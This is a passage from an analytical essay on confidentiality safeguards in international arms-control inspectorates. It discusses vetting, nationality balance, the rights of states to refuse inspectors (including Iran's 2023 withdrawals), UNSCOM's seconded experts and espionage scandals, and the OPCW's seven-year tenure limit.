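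Hinton sued in 1984 and got his clearance about a week after the judge held a conference on the case. He continued the suit, and in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986) the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order and barred the government from enforcing it. The judge objected that the order did not define "loyalty" or "derogatory information", or require investigators to check whether their information was accurate. The loyalty board could send damaging material to an employer before the person had a chance to answer it. The government also applied the check to every post, without trying to show which ones were sensitive.

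Both courts ruled on free speech and fair procedure. Neither found that vetting does not work, and the Pennsylvania judge left room for a narrower, better-explained scheme. A government could make a far stronger case for checking inspectors who read a rival's production records than for checking a doctor writing a monograph.

### Did a clearance predict loyalty?

The screening produced very few adverse findings. A footnote to the Hinton judgment quotes testimony to a House of Representatives committee in the early 1960s that the UN had dismissed one person on loyalty grounds by 1963. The witness added, of applicants, that "In many instances they determine not to select for that particular reason."

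No one can tell whether this shows that the checks kept out the wrong people, as a defender could argue. The UN never hired the people it turned away, so there is no record of how they would have behaved, and the order's list of suspect activities mixed spying with opinions and friendships.

The American government's vetting of its own employees gives more direct evidence, because different officials sometimes judged the same person. In one Supreme Court case, summarised on the legal site Justia, a federal agency's loyalty board twice cleared a special consultant. A higher board then took up the case on its own initiative, found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty and barred him from federal service for three years. The State Department also cleared John Service, a diplomat, but dismissed him in 1951 under the domestic loyalty programme after the same higher board intervened (Handler, 2026,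 *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*). The Supreme Court later ruled for both men on procedural grounds.

If two boards can reach opposite conclusions about the same person, at least one of them was wrong, and a clearance depends partly on who decides it. The loyalty programme cases come from a period of unusual political alarm, and a modern investigator would ask better questions, about debts and foreign payments rather than political meetings. Modern clearances may be more reliable, but the loyalty programmes provide no evidence that clearances are reliable.

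Even with better questions, most of the people a check flags will be innocent, because few recruits ever betray a secret. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 recruits will one day do so, and that a check flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest ones. These figures are invented and probably overstate the accuracy of real checks. The check would flag 4 future leakers and about 50 innocent people. An organisation that rejects all 54 avoids most of the future leakers, but it treats 50 people unjustly and loses their skills. One that waits for proof will have trouble telling the 4 from the 50.

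### Whose loyalty?

The remaining premise, that an inspectorate wants staff who are loyal to their state, plainly conflicts with the treaty language that forbids staff to take instructions from any government. The American government's own defence of the order shows this conflict. In the Hinton case, its lawyers argued that without screening, an organisation might put a politically unsuitable American on a "balanced" team and wrongly believe that the team fairly represented the interests of the United States.

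On that view, an American official's job is to represent America, and an inspector who shared it would be a delegate with access to other countries' secrets. If every member state screened its citizens on the same basis, the secretariat would consist entirely of people chosen for their loyalty to their own governments, and a chemical company in India would have good reason to wonder who was reading its batch records. The United States seems to have been the only country to ask for such screening, at least at the WHO, which according to the First Circuit apparently had no similar agreement with any other country.

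The premise is partly right, though. Someone who has sold his own country's secrets for money would probably sell the OPCW's too. The order's list included the deliberate, unauthorised disclosure of confidential information learned in an earlier job, which an inspectorate would want to know about. An inspectorate shares a government's interest in how someone has handled secrets, but not in what the person thinks of the government.

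This suggests a more modest use of national records. The organisation could ask a recruit's government, and the governments of other countries where he or she has lived, for specified facts such as criminal convictions and findings of unauthorised disclosure. It could do so only for posts whose written descriptions include access to the more sensitive material. The candidate would see the answers and be able to dispute them, and the Director-General would decide. This would meet most of the American judges' objections and avoid the Duberg problem, since no government would be judging anyone's loyalty. It would not stop a government from lying on behalf of its own agent.

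### What a check before hiring can find

A background check can find things that have already happened and left a trace, such as a false degree, a conviction, a hidden former employer or a large unexplained debt. People hired in mid-career, with at least five years of work behind them, have a work history to examine. The check also costs little compared with the damage a leak could do, and it probably deters some people with a good deal to hide.

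Vetting at recruitment cannot detect a motive that develops later. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of the agency's Soviet agents to Moscow, joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets in 1985, when he was short of money and going through a divorce. Later checks can fail too, as Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. One notorious case cannot show how often people with a clean record change after they are hired, but it does show that they can change a great deal.

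The American programme made little allowance for changes in a person's circumstances after vetting. Under the amended order, an applicant with a favourable earlier file check usually did not need another if he came straight from a federal job or another international organisation. An inspectorate that took this danger seriously would repeat its questions about money, outside work and foreign contacts every year or two while the inspector still has access. Regular questions also have a drawback, since staff who expect to be punished for honest answers will stop giving them. For an inspector in debt, a loan or a quiet transfer may be more useful than an investigation.

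Even repeated vetting would not prevent carelessness, or keep an inspector from giving officials the benefit of the doubt after years of dealing with them.

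## Nationality balance and the right to refuse an inspector

A vetting office in The Hague can do little about a government that vouches falsely for its own agent. Nationality rules are based on the suspicion that any official may favour her home country, and are meant to limit the harm without judging her individually. The three kinds of rule have quite different effects. Suppose an Indian chemist applies to the OPCW. Under the recruitment rule, the Director-General should draw staff from as many member countries as possible, which may count against her if the secretariat already employs many Indians. An exclusion rule keeps her off certain inspection teams because of the countries involved, however good her record. The right of refusal lets any State Party bar her by name from its territory.

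### Where the staff come from

The Convention sets no quotas for nationalities. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Composition of the Technical Secretariat* (2022) lists all 392 people who held fixed-term contracts on 15 February 2022, and they came from 74 countries. Well over half of the 193 members had nobody on the list. The Netherlands had 67, although 54 of those held support posts, which organisations often fill locally. Sorting the nationalities into the treaty's five regions gives this picture:

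| Region | All fixed-term staff | Professional and senior posts in the Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US, Canada and Australia) | 197 (50%) | 34 (38%) |
| Asia | 63 (16%) | 22 (25%) |
| Eastern Europe | 58 (15%) | 12 (13%) |
| Africa | 48 (12%) | 12 (13%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26 (7%) | 9 (10%) |

The western group has only about 30 member states, so roughly 15% of the membership supplied half the staff. The Inspectorate was more evenly spread across regions, but a few countries held many of their regions' posts. Brazil held 7 of the 9 Latin American posts, Zimbabwe 7 of the 12 African ones and India 9 of the 22 Asian ones. Many of these inspectors will since have reached the seven-year limit, so today's shares may differ. The Director-General still reports the composition every year, and the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the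 Executive Council* (2025) records that the Council noted the latest report that July.

The Conference was dissatisfied with the spread of nationalities and adopted the OPCW's *Action Plan on Geographical Representation* on 30 November 2023. The plan mostly concerns who applies. If any region supplies fewer than 15% of the candidates for a post by the deadline, the secretariat should extend the advertisement and alert governments. The plan also calls for selection panels with members from different regions, interview training material for every candidate and compulsory feedback for those who reach the final interview. It raises the stipend for interns by 20%, since unpaid or badly paid internships favour people from rich countries. The appointing official gets a file that covers geography, but can still choose anyone on merit.

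In March 2024 the Executive Council adopted a framework, a programme and a monitoring mechanism (OPCW, *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation*, 2024), and the Conference reviews progress each year. The Council's original request, published in July 2023 (OPCW, 2023), also included a progress report midway to the next Review Conference. Governments are still pressing for further improvement, including India in its *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2025), although in 2022 India had 18 people on the staff, more than any country except the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

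The plan's stated aim is a "more equitable and diverse geographical distribution", and it does not mention confidentiality. The same complaint about under-represented regions recurs in the dispute over rehiring former staff. Any benefit to secrecy from nationality balance is mostly a side effect of the argument over fair representation.

### How a government refuses an inspector

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex), the secretariat sends each State Party a list of proposed inspectors and inspection assistants, with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. The state acknowledges the list immediately and then has 30 days to refuse anyone on it in writing, with or without giving a reason. Anyone it does not refuse counts as designated. A refused inspector cannot take part in verification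 on that state's territory or anywhere else under its control, but can still inspect other countries.

Each government has to review the list of inspectors. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* gives this job to the National Authority, which works under the control of the central government and is to "scrutinise and accept list of Inspectors".

A state can also object to an inspector it has already accepted. The objection takes effect 30 days after the secretariat receives it. Once the secretariat has notified the state of an inspection, however, the state cannot have anyone removed from that team, even if a name on the list worries it. Notice for an ordinary Schedule 2 plant can be as short as 48 hours. In practice, a state must therefore decide about inspectors before it knows which plants they will visit, and a refusal covers every plant in the country.

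If refusals leave too few inspectors, or otherwise hamper the secretariat's work, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. The Annex does not specify what the Council can then do.

The exclusion of nationals is strictest for challenge inspections, in which one State Party demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another that it suspects of cheating. Part X of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the team. Only inspectors whom the Director-General has designated for challenge inspections, chosen from the routine inspectors, can take part. The accusing state can send an observer only if the accused state agrees. The OPCW (2025) recorded no request for a challenge inspection in 2024, and no state had made one in earlier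 years, so this exclusion has never been applied in a real challenge inspection.

The designation rules for routine inspections do not ban inspectors from inspecting plants in their own country. A Director-General who thinks it unwise to send a French inspector to a French plant can choose someone else.

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, gives states more power to refuse inspectors than the OPCW's rules do. The agency's Director General proposes each inspector by name and can designate only those the state accepts. The state has 30 days to reply, and if it doesn't, the inspector is not accepted, whereas the OPCW treats silence as acceptance. A state can also ask the IAEA to withdraw an inspector at any time, and the withdrawal is immediate. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-nation governing body.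 In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives its inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Under the Protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state rejects her within three months.

### What a mixed staff protects

The case for nationality balance as a secrecy measure is that no government or alliance has enough people in the secretariat to control its files, and that colleagues of other nationalities will notice what an official does. In February 2022 the OPCW's Verification Division, which handles the declarations, had 33 professionals of 23 nationalities, including two Chinese, an American, a Russian and an Iranian. An analyst who wanted to suppress an awkward declaration from a friendly state would have had to get past colleagues with no reason to help.

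Mixing nationalities is a good safeguard against bias, because colleagues can see a changed record or a slanted report. It does much less against espionage. An analyst can read a file she is authorized to read and describe it to her embassy that evening without altering the file, so a colleague of another nationality would see only her normal work.

The objection to balance goes further and holds that it makes espionage more likely, because every additional nationality brings another government that might press a member of staff. Suppose each nationality in a unit carries a 2% chance, over some years, that its government will successfully press one of its people there. With *n* nationalities, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one government succeeds is

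1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance is 2% for a unit of one nationality, about 10% for five and about 37% for 23. The 2% is invented, and governments differ greatly in how hard they would try, but the calculation shows that the objection has merit.

How much a government could learn depends on both the mix of nationalities and the limits on access. If all the staff came from one country, that country's government would get the whole archive, and probably nobody inside would object. In a mixed secretariat that properly enforces need-to-know access, a government that compromises one official gets only what that official can open. Without access limits, balance could make the secrets less safe, since a staff drawn from 23 countries would give each of those governments a possible route to everything.

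Governments can also obtain secrets without help from a compatriot on the staff. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Russia almost certainly had nationals on the staff at the time (it had 12 in 2022), so either they could not supply what Russia wanted or it preferred not to ask them. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 describes a high volume of cyberattacks, some aimed specifically at its staff, and a phishing email can deceive an official of any nationality. Excluding nationals of hostile states would therefore probably protect secrets less than it seems to.

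### A rival's compatriot on the team

A routine industrial inspection tests all of this more severely than office work does. Suppose a German firm makes a Schedule 2 chemical by an unusually efficient route, and its main competitor is in India. The secretariat sends a Canadian, a Hungarian, a Brazilian and an Indian to inspect the plant.

The coincidence would not be rare. If the secretariat had drawn teams of four at random from the 89 professional posts in the 2022 Inspectorate, about 35% of those teams would have included at least one Indian inspector. Real selection depends on skills and availability, but a country with many good chemists is likely to have both inspectors abroad and competing firms at home.

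Suppose first that the Indian inspector wants to hurt the German firm by having the team record an unjustified "uncertainty" in its material balance. She would have to persuade three colleagues who have seen the same batch records and have no stake in the outcome. The German escorts would also read the draft. A mixed team is a strong protection against this, much stronger than a team of four Indian inspectors would be.

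Now suppose she only wants to remember the reaction conditions and pass them on. The Canadian can watch her all day without seeing anything wrong. He might even help her by asking a good question at the briefing that she had not thought of. Her colleagues' nationalities add almost no protection, so the German firm has to rely on managed access, her honesty and whatever her secrecy agreement is worth.

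However, the other three inspectors add little danger in this case. The Hungarian government would gain little from the process if no Hungarian firm could use it. Only governments with a use for the secret matter. There may be two or three of these for a specialised commercial process, and there could be dozens for a better way of making a nerve agent. The objection that balancing nationalities increases the number of governments able to pressure staff is therefore much stronger for weapons secrets than for most industrial ones.

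Germany could have refused the Indian inspector in advance, but that would have barred her from every German plant, including the many with no Indian competitor. The Director-General could leave Indians off this one team, but would need to know who the firm's competitors are, and for many chemicals the list would be long. Leaving out nationals of China, Germany, India and the United States would have removed 22 of the 89 inspectors. The remaining inspectors would travel more, and the excluded ones would learn less about the plants that require the most expertise.

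Nationality is also only a rough indicator of an inspector's interests. A Canadian who worked for an Indian competitor for ten years before joining the OPCW is a greater danger to a German firm than an Indian who came from a university. Dual citizenship makes nationality even less reliable, and the OPCW's composition table counts people by "primary citizenship". A better rule for industrial inspections would be based on past employers and financial interests, and would apply plant by plant. The German government already receives each inspector's professional experience with the list of inspectors, but it cannot ask that a particular inspector be kept away from a particular factory.

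### Iran and the enrichment inspectors

The right to refuse an inspector is usually easy to defend. A government that admits foreigners to its military sites can reasonably want some say over who they are, and fewer states might have joined these treaties without that right. Iran's use of the right in 2023 is the strongest argument against it.

Iran enriches uranium in underground halls at Natanz and Fordow, using chains of centrifuges called cascades. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without declaring it. Samples taken soon afterwards contained particles enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. Inspectors can spot such a change only if they know what the pipework should look like.

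On 16 September 2023 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, announced that Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several inspectors, shortly after removing another. They were among the agency's most experienced, with unusual knowledge of enrichment, and he estimated the loss at about a third of the core group working on Iran. Press reports put the number at eight and described them as French and German. A few days earlier the United States, Britain, France and Germany had led a statement criticising Iran at the Board of Governors, and Iran's foreign ministry said the withdrawals were a response to those countries' political use of the board. Grossi accepted that the safeguards agreement formally allowed the withdrawals but condemned them as a serious blow to the agency's work.

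Iran could refuse these people without alleging that any of them had spied or leaked, and it could point out that it still accepted well over a hundred other inspectors. In January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, it had refused 38 inspectors at once, and the agency responded that it still had enough. Iran refused far fewer people in 2023 but did more damage, because it chose them for what they knew. Both treaties more or less protect the number of inspectors, which does little to stop a state from removing the best ones.

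The withdrawals also show how a refusal can penalize a nationality. The French and German inspectors had made no policy in Vienna and answered to the agency, but Iran treated them as if they belonged to their governments, a view of international staff that the treaties reject. Other inspectors could also learn to avoid annoying a country they hope to keep working on, and the most valuable specialists have the most to lose.

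The referral procedure achieved little. In June 2024 the board passed a resolution calling on Iran, among other things, to reverse the withdrawals, but Iran did not reverse them. That November, when Grossi visited Tehran, Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. The board passed another critical resolution within days, and Iran did not accept the inspectors.

Since then a much larger loss of access has overshadowed the dispute over a few names. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan on 22 June. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some returned in late August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. UN sanctions came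 back into force later that month, and Iran declared the Cairo terms void in November after another board resolution. As of January 2026, inspectors had returned to sites that the bombing had missed, but not to the three it had hit. The agency last estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day of the Israeli attack, and it had not been able to check where that uranium was.

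War and sanctions would have ended normal inspections whoever was on the list, so the refusals are not to blame for that. The refusals weakened inspections in the 21 months before the attack, when the agency still had regular access to the enrichment halls but sent inspectors who knew them less well. Nobody can say what the excluded inspectors would have noticed.

The OPCW's version of the rule would have changed little. Its 30-day delay would have let the experienced inspectors make a few more visits, and its ban on removing people from an announced team would have protected those visits. After that, Iran would have had the right to refuse the inspectors under the OPCW's rule too.

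A tighter rule could borrow from jury selection in American courts, where a lawyer can strike a few jurors without explanation but has to give the judge a good reason for striking any others. An inspected state might refuse, say, three inspectors a year without giving a reason. To refuse more, it would have to justify its objection in confidence to a small panel, and the inspector would keep working until the panel ruled. The state could still block someone it believed to be a spy. Adding this limit to an existing treaty would be difficult because it would need the consent of the states whose power it would reduce. A new inspectorate could include the limit from the start, when governments do not yet know whose inspectors they will want to refuse.

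## Staff lent by governments

The French and German inspectors whom Iran removed worked for the IAEA, but some international inspectors remain government staff. In a secondment, a government or firm temporarily lends someone to an organisation and expects them to return.

Two Indian chemists might work in the same treaty secretariat on different terms. The first answered an advertisement and resigned from her old job. The organisation pays her and decides whether to promote her, and she will have to find work when she leaves. The second is on a two-year loan from a defence laboratory, which may still pay his salary, and his next promotion depends on his superiors there. Both may have signed the same secrecy undertaking. If an Indian official asks what they saw in a German plant, the first can refuse with little risk to her career, but the second is being asked by his employer. He may not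 even think of answering as spying, since most people who return from an assignment report on it to their boss.

### How UNSCOM borrowed its experts

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Ewen Buchanan, UNSCOM's spokesman from 1995, said in an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks. The UN also gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other costs in Iraq.

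When UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office for a new spokesman, the Foreign Office found Buchanan and paid him. Charles Duelfer, the American deputy head, was on loan from the State Department, according to the Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

Borrowing people made sense at the time because everyone expected the work to take about six months. Buchanan recalled that the UN's own system took six months to buy a photocopier, whereas UNSCOM could ask a government for a photo interpreter for half a year. But few governments had the right experts and were willing to lend them. Many refused, and Buchanan conceded that the teams had what might be called a bias towards "western Anglo-Saxon" countries.

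UNSCOM's borrowed experts signed a promise not to pass information to the governments that paid them. According to a newspaper report from early 1998, it was no secret that some passed it on anyway. The report was quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), which opposed American policy in Iraq. Buchanan's interviewer told him that Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, had acknowledged that some information might reach the experts' governments. Buchanan replied that this was "impossible to police".

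### Two eavesdropping operations

In early 1999 American newspapers reported two separate operations, only one of which UNSCOM's leaders knew about. This was more serious than inspectors reporting to the governments that employed them.

The known operation began as an attempt to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio equipment that picked up the coded messages of Iraq's innermost security forces. The inspectors delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The security units that hid the weapons material also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help anyone who wanted to overthrow him. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, said that the United States took over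 the operation that spring and automated the equipment so that it could listen from a distance.

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspectors' work. But in January 1999, confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told Gellman (1999) of the Washington Post that Annan had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government.

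The second operation collected intelligence unrelated to Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. In March 1999 Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. At least two more of the technicians on loan worked for the CIA's clandestine service. UNSCOM had no use for the material, and one inspector said it had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's "troop rotation policy".

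UNSCOM's director of operations, the US Air Force colonel James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who told UNSCOM very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman's sources also claimed that the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation so that headquarters staff would not interfere with it. (Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.) If this account is right, the United States had lent UNSCOM the technicians, the manager who questioned them and the deputy head of the organisation. An inspectorate can usually survive one disloyal official if his supervisors are independent of the government he serves, but on this account several of these supervisors were not.

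The evidence is good but incomplete. Gellman relied on classified documents and unnamed government employees. American spokesmen, who had earlier denied putting agents on the teams, declined to repeat the denial. Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have found the antennas. Two years later Buchanan still did not know how much of it was true, though he noticed that nobody in Washington had called it nonsense. Ritter made wider claims, including one, reported in *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999), that the CIA had placed people on inspection teams from 1992. CBS News noted that he did not prove all of his claims.

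Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekeus, at first told reporters, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Riley's *Now Butler Admits UN May Have Fed Iraqi Secrets to US* (1999) reported that within days he conceded that intelligence from his team might have reached the United States in secret, though he denied any part in it. Buchanan complained that the spying story had unfairly tainted thousands of people who had left comfortable jobs to handle toxic weapons in a hostile country.

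Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying since 1991. For years the accusation looked like an excuse for obstruction, and it partly was, because Iraq was also hiding weapons. The revelations of spying did not end UNSCOM's inspections, since it had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. But they made it much harder to argue that it should return.

### UNMOVIC hires its own inspectors

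In January 1999 the Security Council called for a panel to review Iraqi disarmament. The panel, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, reported in March. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and it wanted an inspection system at least as intrusive as before. But it advised using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

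In December 1999 Security Council resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), run by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. His organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) put most of the staff on UN contracts and pay, so Article 100's ban on outside instructions covered them. For rare skills, UNMOVIC would keep a roster of specialists, train them in advance and give them UN contracts when it called them up. It could still use government-paid experts, but only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

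The plan also changed how intelligence reached the inspectors. Only Blix and a single office would receive what governments offered, and the official in charge of that office would share sensitive items only with people Blix had named. Information was not to flow out, except that officials could ask governments for clarification and tell them what would be useful. Even so, asking for satellite pictures of a particular factory reveals that the inspectors suspect it.

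UNMOVIC was visibly more independent than UNSCOM. It did not have to tell London whom it hired, whereas UNSCOM had asked London to choose its spokesman. Asked in Parliament in October 2002 how many Britons worked at UNMOVIC, a British minister answered that there were seven "as far as we are aware" (Hansard, 2002). Still, Blix could not rule out spies on his team and promised to order off any intelligence agents, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

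The new rule made it harder to keep experienced staff. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, probably most of them because of the long break in inspections. Those still on government contracts had to compete for the new posts.

It is less clear whether UNMOVIC also lost intelligence. A former UNSCOM inspector wrote in Dawn that the new inspectors had fewer outside sources than he had, but he blamed this on Iraq's suppliers, who knew they were breaking the law and would not cooperate. Blix thought secure handling would attract better intelligence, and told International Information Programs, a US government information service, that governments would otherwise hold back their best information.

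Inspections resumed in November 2002 and stopped in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections and found no evidence of revived weapons programmes. Blix later said that visits to sites suggested by governments had found something in only three cases, and never a weapon of mass destruction. The Americans who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles either. UNMOVIC's record is good, but it does not show whether UN employees are as good as borrowed experts at finding hidden weapons, because there was very little to find in 2002 and UNSCOM's task had been harder.

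### Paid by the UN, on loan from Moscow

UNMOVIC's plan relied on UN contracts to make inspectors independent of their governments. The Soviet Union had shown earlier that a UN salary is not enough to secure that independence. It let its citizens join the UN secretariat only on fixed-term loan, and defectors reported that it also took back part of these employees' pay.

Vladimir Yakimetz worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977. His last contract ran until 26 December 1983, and his letter of appointment described him as "on secondment" from the Soviet government, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. The head of his office intended to ask for another extension. On 9 February 1983 Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the next day he told the Soviet ambassador to the UN that he was leaving Soviet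 government service.

The UN let Yakimetz's contract lapse. He argued that his years of good service entitled him to reasonable consideration for a permanent post, as the General Assembly had recommended for staff like him. The UN's administrative tribunal rejected his claim in June 1984, and a review committee referred the case to the International Court of Justice.

The Court had two fairly narrow questions to answer. The first was whether the tribunal had failed to decide if the secondment legally barred Yakimetz from further employment, and the judges unanimously found that it had not. The second was whether the tribunal had misapplied the UN Charter. In May 1987 the Court answered no by eleven votes to three, with Judges Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen dissenting, according to its page on the *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987). Schwebel argued that the UN had never really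 given Yakimetz the consideration it owed him.

The opinion left Yakimetz without a job, though it did not give governments a veto over UN appointments. The UN would still normally extend a secondment only if the lending government agreed. Other Soviet officials could therefore see that they might lose their posts if they broke with Moscow, even when their UN managers wanted to keep them.

### Cost-free experts at the IAEA

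The IAEA still takes staff at governments' expense and calls them cost-free experts. Its *Cost-free experts* describes three types. The donor government selects the candidates for all three, but the agency keeps more control over some types than others.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM expert | The lending government, with the UN covering living costs in Iraq | A signed promise not to report home |
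| UNMOVIC inspector | The UN | Article 100 of the Charter; confidentiality rules |
| IAEA type A | The IAEA, with the donor's money | IAEA staff rules; no managerial or decision-making role; seven years at most |
| IAEA type B | The donor directly | No access to confidential safeguards information; three years at most |

Type C resembles type B, except that the IAEA shares the cost with a donor from a developing country whose currency is not convertible.

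An expert in the Department of Safeguards, which runs the inspections, must be type A to see information marked Safeguards Confidential. The Director General appoints type A experts, and they cannot take instructions from any government. This is a sensible compromise with two weaknesses. The ban on decision-making, like a mixed staff, protects against bias better than against espionage. The agency also cannot extend a type A appointment unless the donor government, which pays for it, agrees. This gives the donor some of the hold that Moscow had over Yakimetz, because an expert who wants a third year has a reason to stay on good terms with that government.

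### When borrowing is worth the risk

The best argument for secondment is that an inspectorate without the right experts will be fooled. Perhaps a few hundred people know what a hidden missile-engine line or a biological weapons laboratory looks like from the inside, and most of them work for governments. Many would not give up a secure career for a temporary international job. An inspectorate may need one of them for only six weeks, so a permanent post would be wasteful, and the evidence might be gone by the time the inspectorate had advertised it. Borrowed experts can start within days, and their governments have already cleared them to handle weapons secrets.

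Secondment also makes divided loyalties easier to see. The inspectorate knows who employs a borrowed expert and can restrict his access accordingly, whereas a spy on the permanent staff is hard to identify. The results in Iraq support secondment too. Borrowed staff did most of the work there, and the Amorim panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes had gone.

Defenders of this practice accept the danger under certain conditions. In Buchanan's interview, the test was whether governments used the information to disarm Iraq, which was UNSCOM's purpose, or to kill Saddam Hussein, which was not. That distinction is reasonable but hard to apply once governments have the information, especially when the same Iraqi units guarded both the weapons and the president.

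The American officials who spoke to Gellman used a looser test. They had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, and decided that the stakes in Iraq were high enough and discovery unlikely enough to justify it. The spying was discovered within three years. James Rubin, the State Department spokesman, would not confirm it, but argued that Iraq was in any case no precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Their being voluntary seems to me the strongest reason for keeping secondment out of them. Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors, but a state that joins a treaty voluntarily can leave it, and a firm that distrusts the inspectors can lobby its government to leave.

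The UNMOVIC and IAEA rules suggest stricter conditions. The organisation should borrow an expert only when it cannot hire someone with the skill, put the expert under its own command, and limit his access to what the task requires. Two further conditions would address what went wrong with Moore and Yakimetz. The lending government should give up the power to recall an expert or block an extension, and the expert's supervisor should not be on loan from the same government. An inspected state or firm could check both of these conditions from a staff list and a contract, but it could not check a promise not to report home that way.

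## The OPCW's seven-year limit and its exceptions

Borrowed experts go home when their government wants them back, but the OPCW's own rules require most of its professionals to leave after seven years at most. The OPCW adopted this limit two years after it was founded, and its members have made exceptions to it for most of the time since.

### Who has to leave

The limit is in Staff Regulation 4.4, which the Conference of the States Parties adopted on 2 July 1999. The OPCW (2018) published the regulations with the five sets of amendments the Conference had made by then.

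Regulation 4.4 makes the OPCW a non-career organisation, so nobody gets a permanent contract. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years. The Director-General can extend it, but extensions are supposed to become harder to get over time. Each one depends on the person's appraisals and on whether the organisation still needs their skills. A chemist might serve three years, then two, then two more, and leave. She has no right to the later contracts, and the Conference confirmed in 2003 that the Director-General can decline to renew at any time before the seventh year.

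Holders of the most senior posts get three years and up to four one-year extensions, which also adds up to seven years. The treaty sets the Director-General's term at four years, renewable once, so she can serve eight years, one more than the managers she appoints.

The seven-year limit covers nearly all professional staff, according to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023). Ambassadors Susannah Gordon of New Zealand and Elizabeth Ward Neiman of Panama led that year's talks on changing the limit. The Director-General can exempt General Service staff, who do clerical and support work, if the OPCW recruited them locally. She can also exempt linguists, after consulting States Parties about language services. Exempt staff still work on fixed-term contracts, but she can keep renewing them.

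These exceptions make sense as personnel policy, because Kenya or Peru is unlikely to want a post held by a records clerk from The Hague, and good interpreters of technical Russian or Arabic are hard to replace. They are odd as a way of protecting secrets, though. A translator may work on inspection reports for twenty-five years, and a registry clerk may handle files from hundreds of plants, while a budget officer who never sees a batch record has to leave after seven years. The access written into each post determines what its holder can open, but nothing in Regulation 4.4 stops that access from continuing until retirement.

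### Moving the deadline

The Conference adopted the limit in 1999 but left the Executive Council to decide when the seven years would start. The start date mattered because many staff had joined at about the same time, when the OPCW opened in 1997. If everyone's seven years had started in July 1999, all those still employed would have reached the limit together in July 2006.

The solution was to spread the departures. On 30 April 2003 the Conference set a target, published by the OPCW (2003), for staff under the limit: from that year, an average of one-seventh of them should leave annually. In an organisation of stable size, this relation holds:

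annual turnover = 1 ÷ average length of stay

If nobody can stay longer than seven years, annual turnover must average at least one-seventh, or about 14%. The Conference therefore chose the slowest turnover that a fully enforced limit would eventually permit.

The OPCW did not fully enforce the limit at first. Until 1 January 2009, the Director-General could keep people beyond seven years as "an exceptional measure". On that date, the number of remaining staff who had passed the limit could be no more than 10% of the number of staff subject to it who were employed on 2 July 1999. By the end of 2009, everyone subject to the limit who had served more than seven years had to leave.

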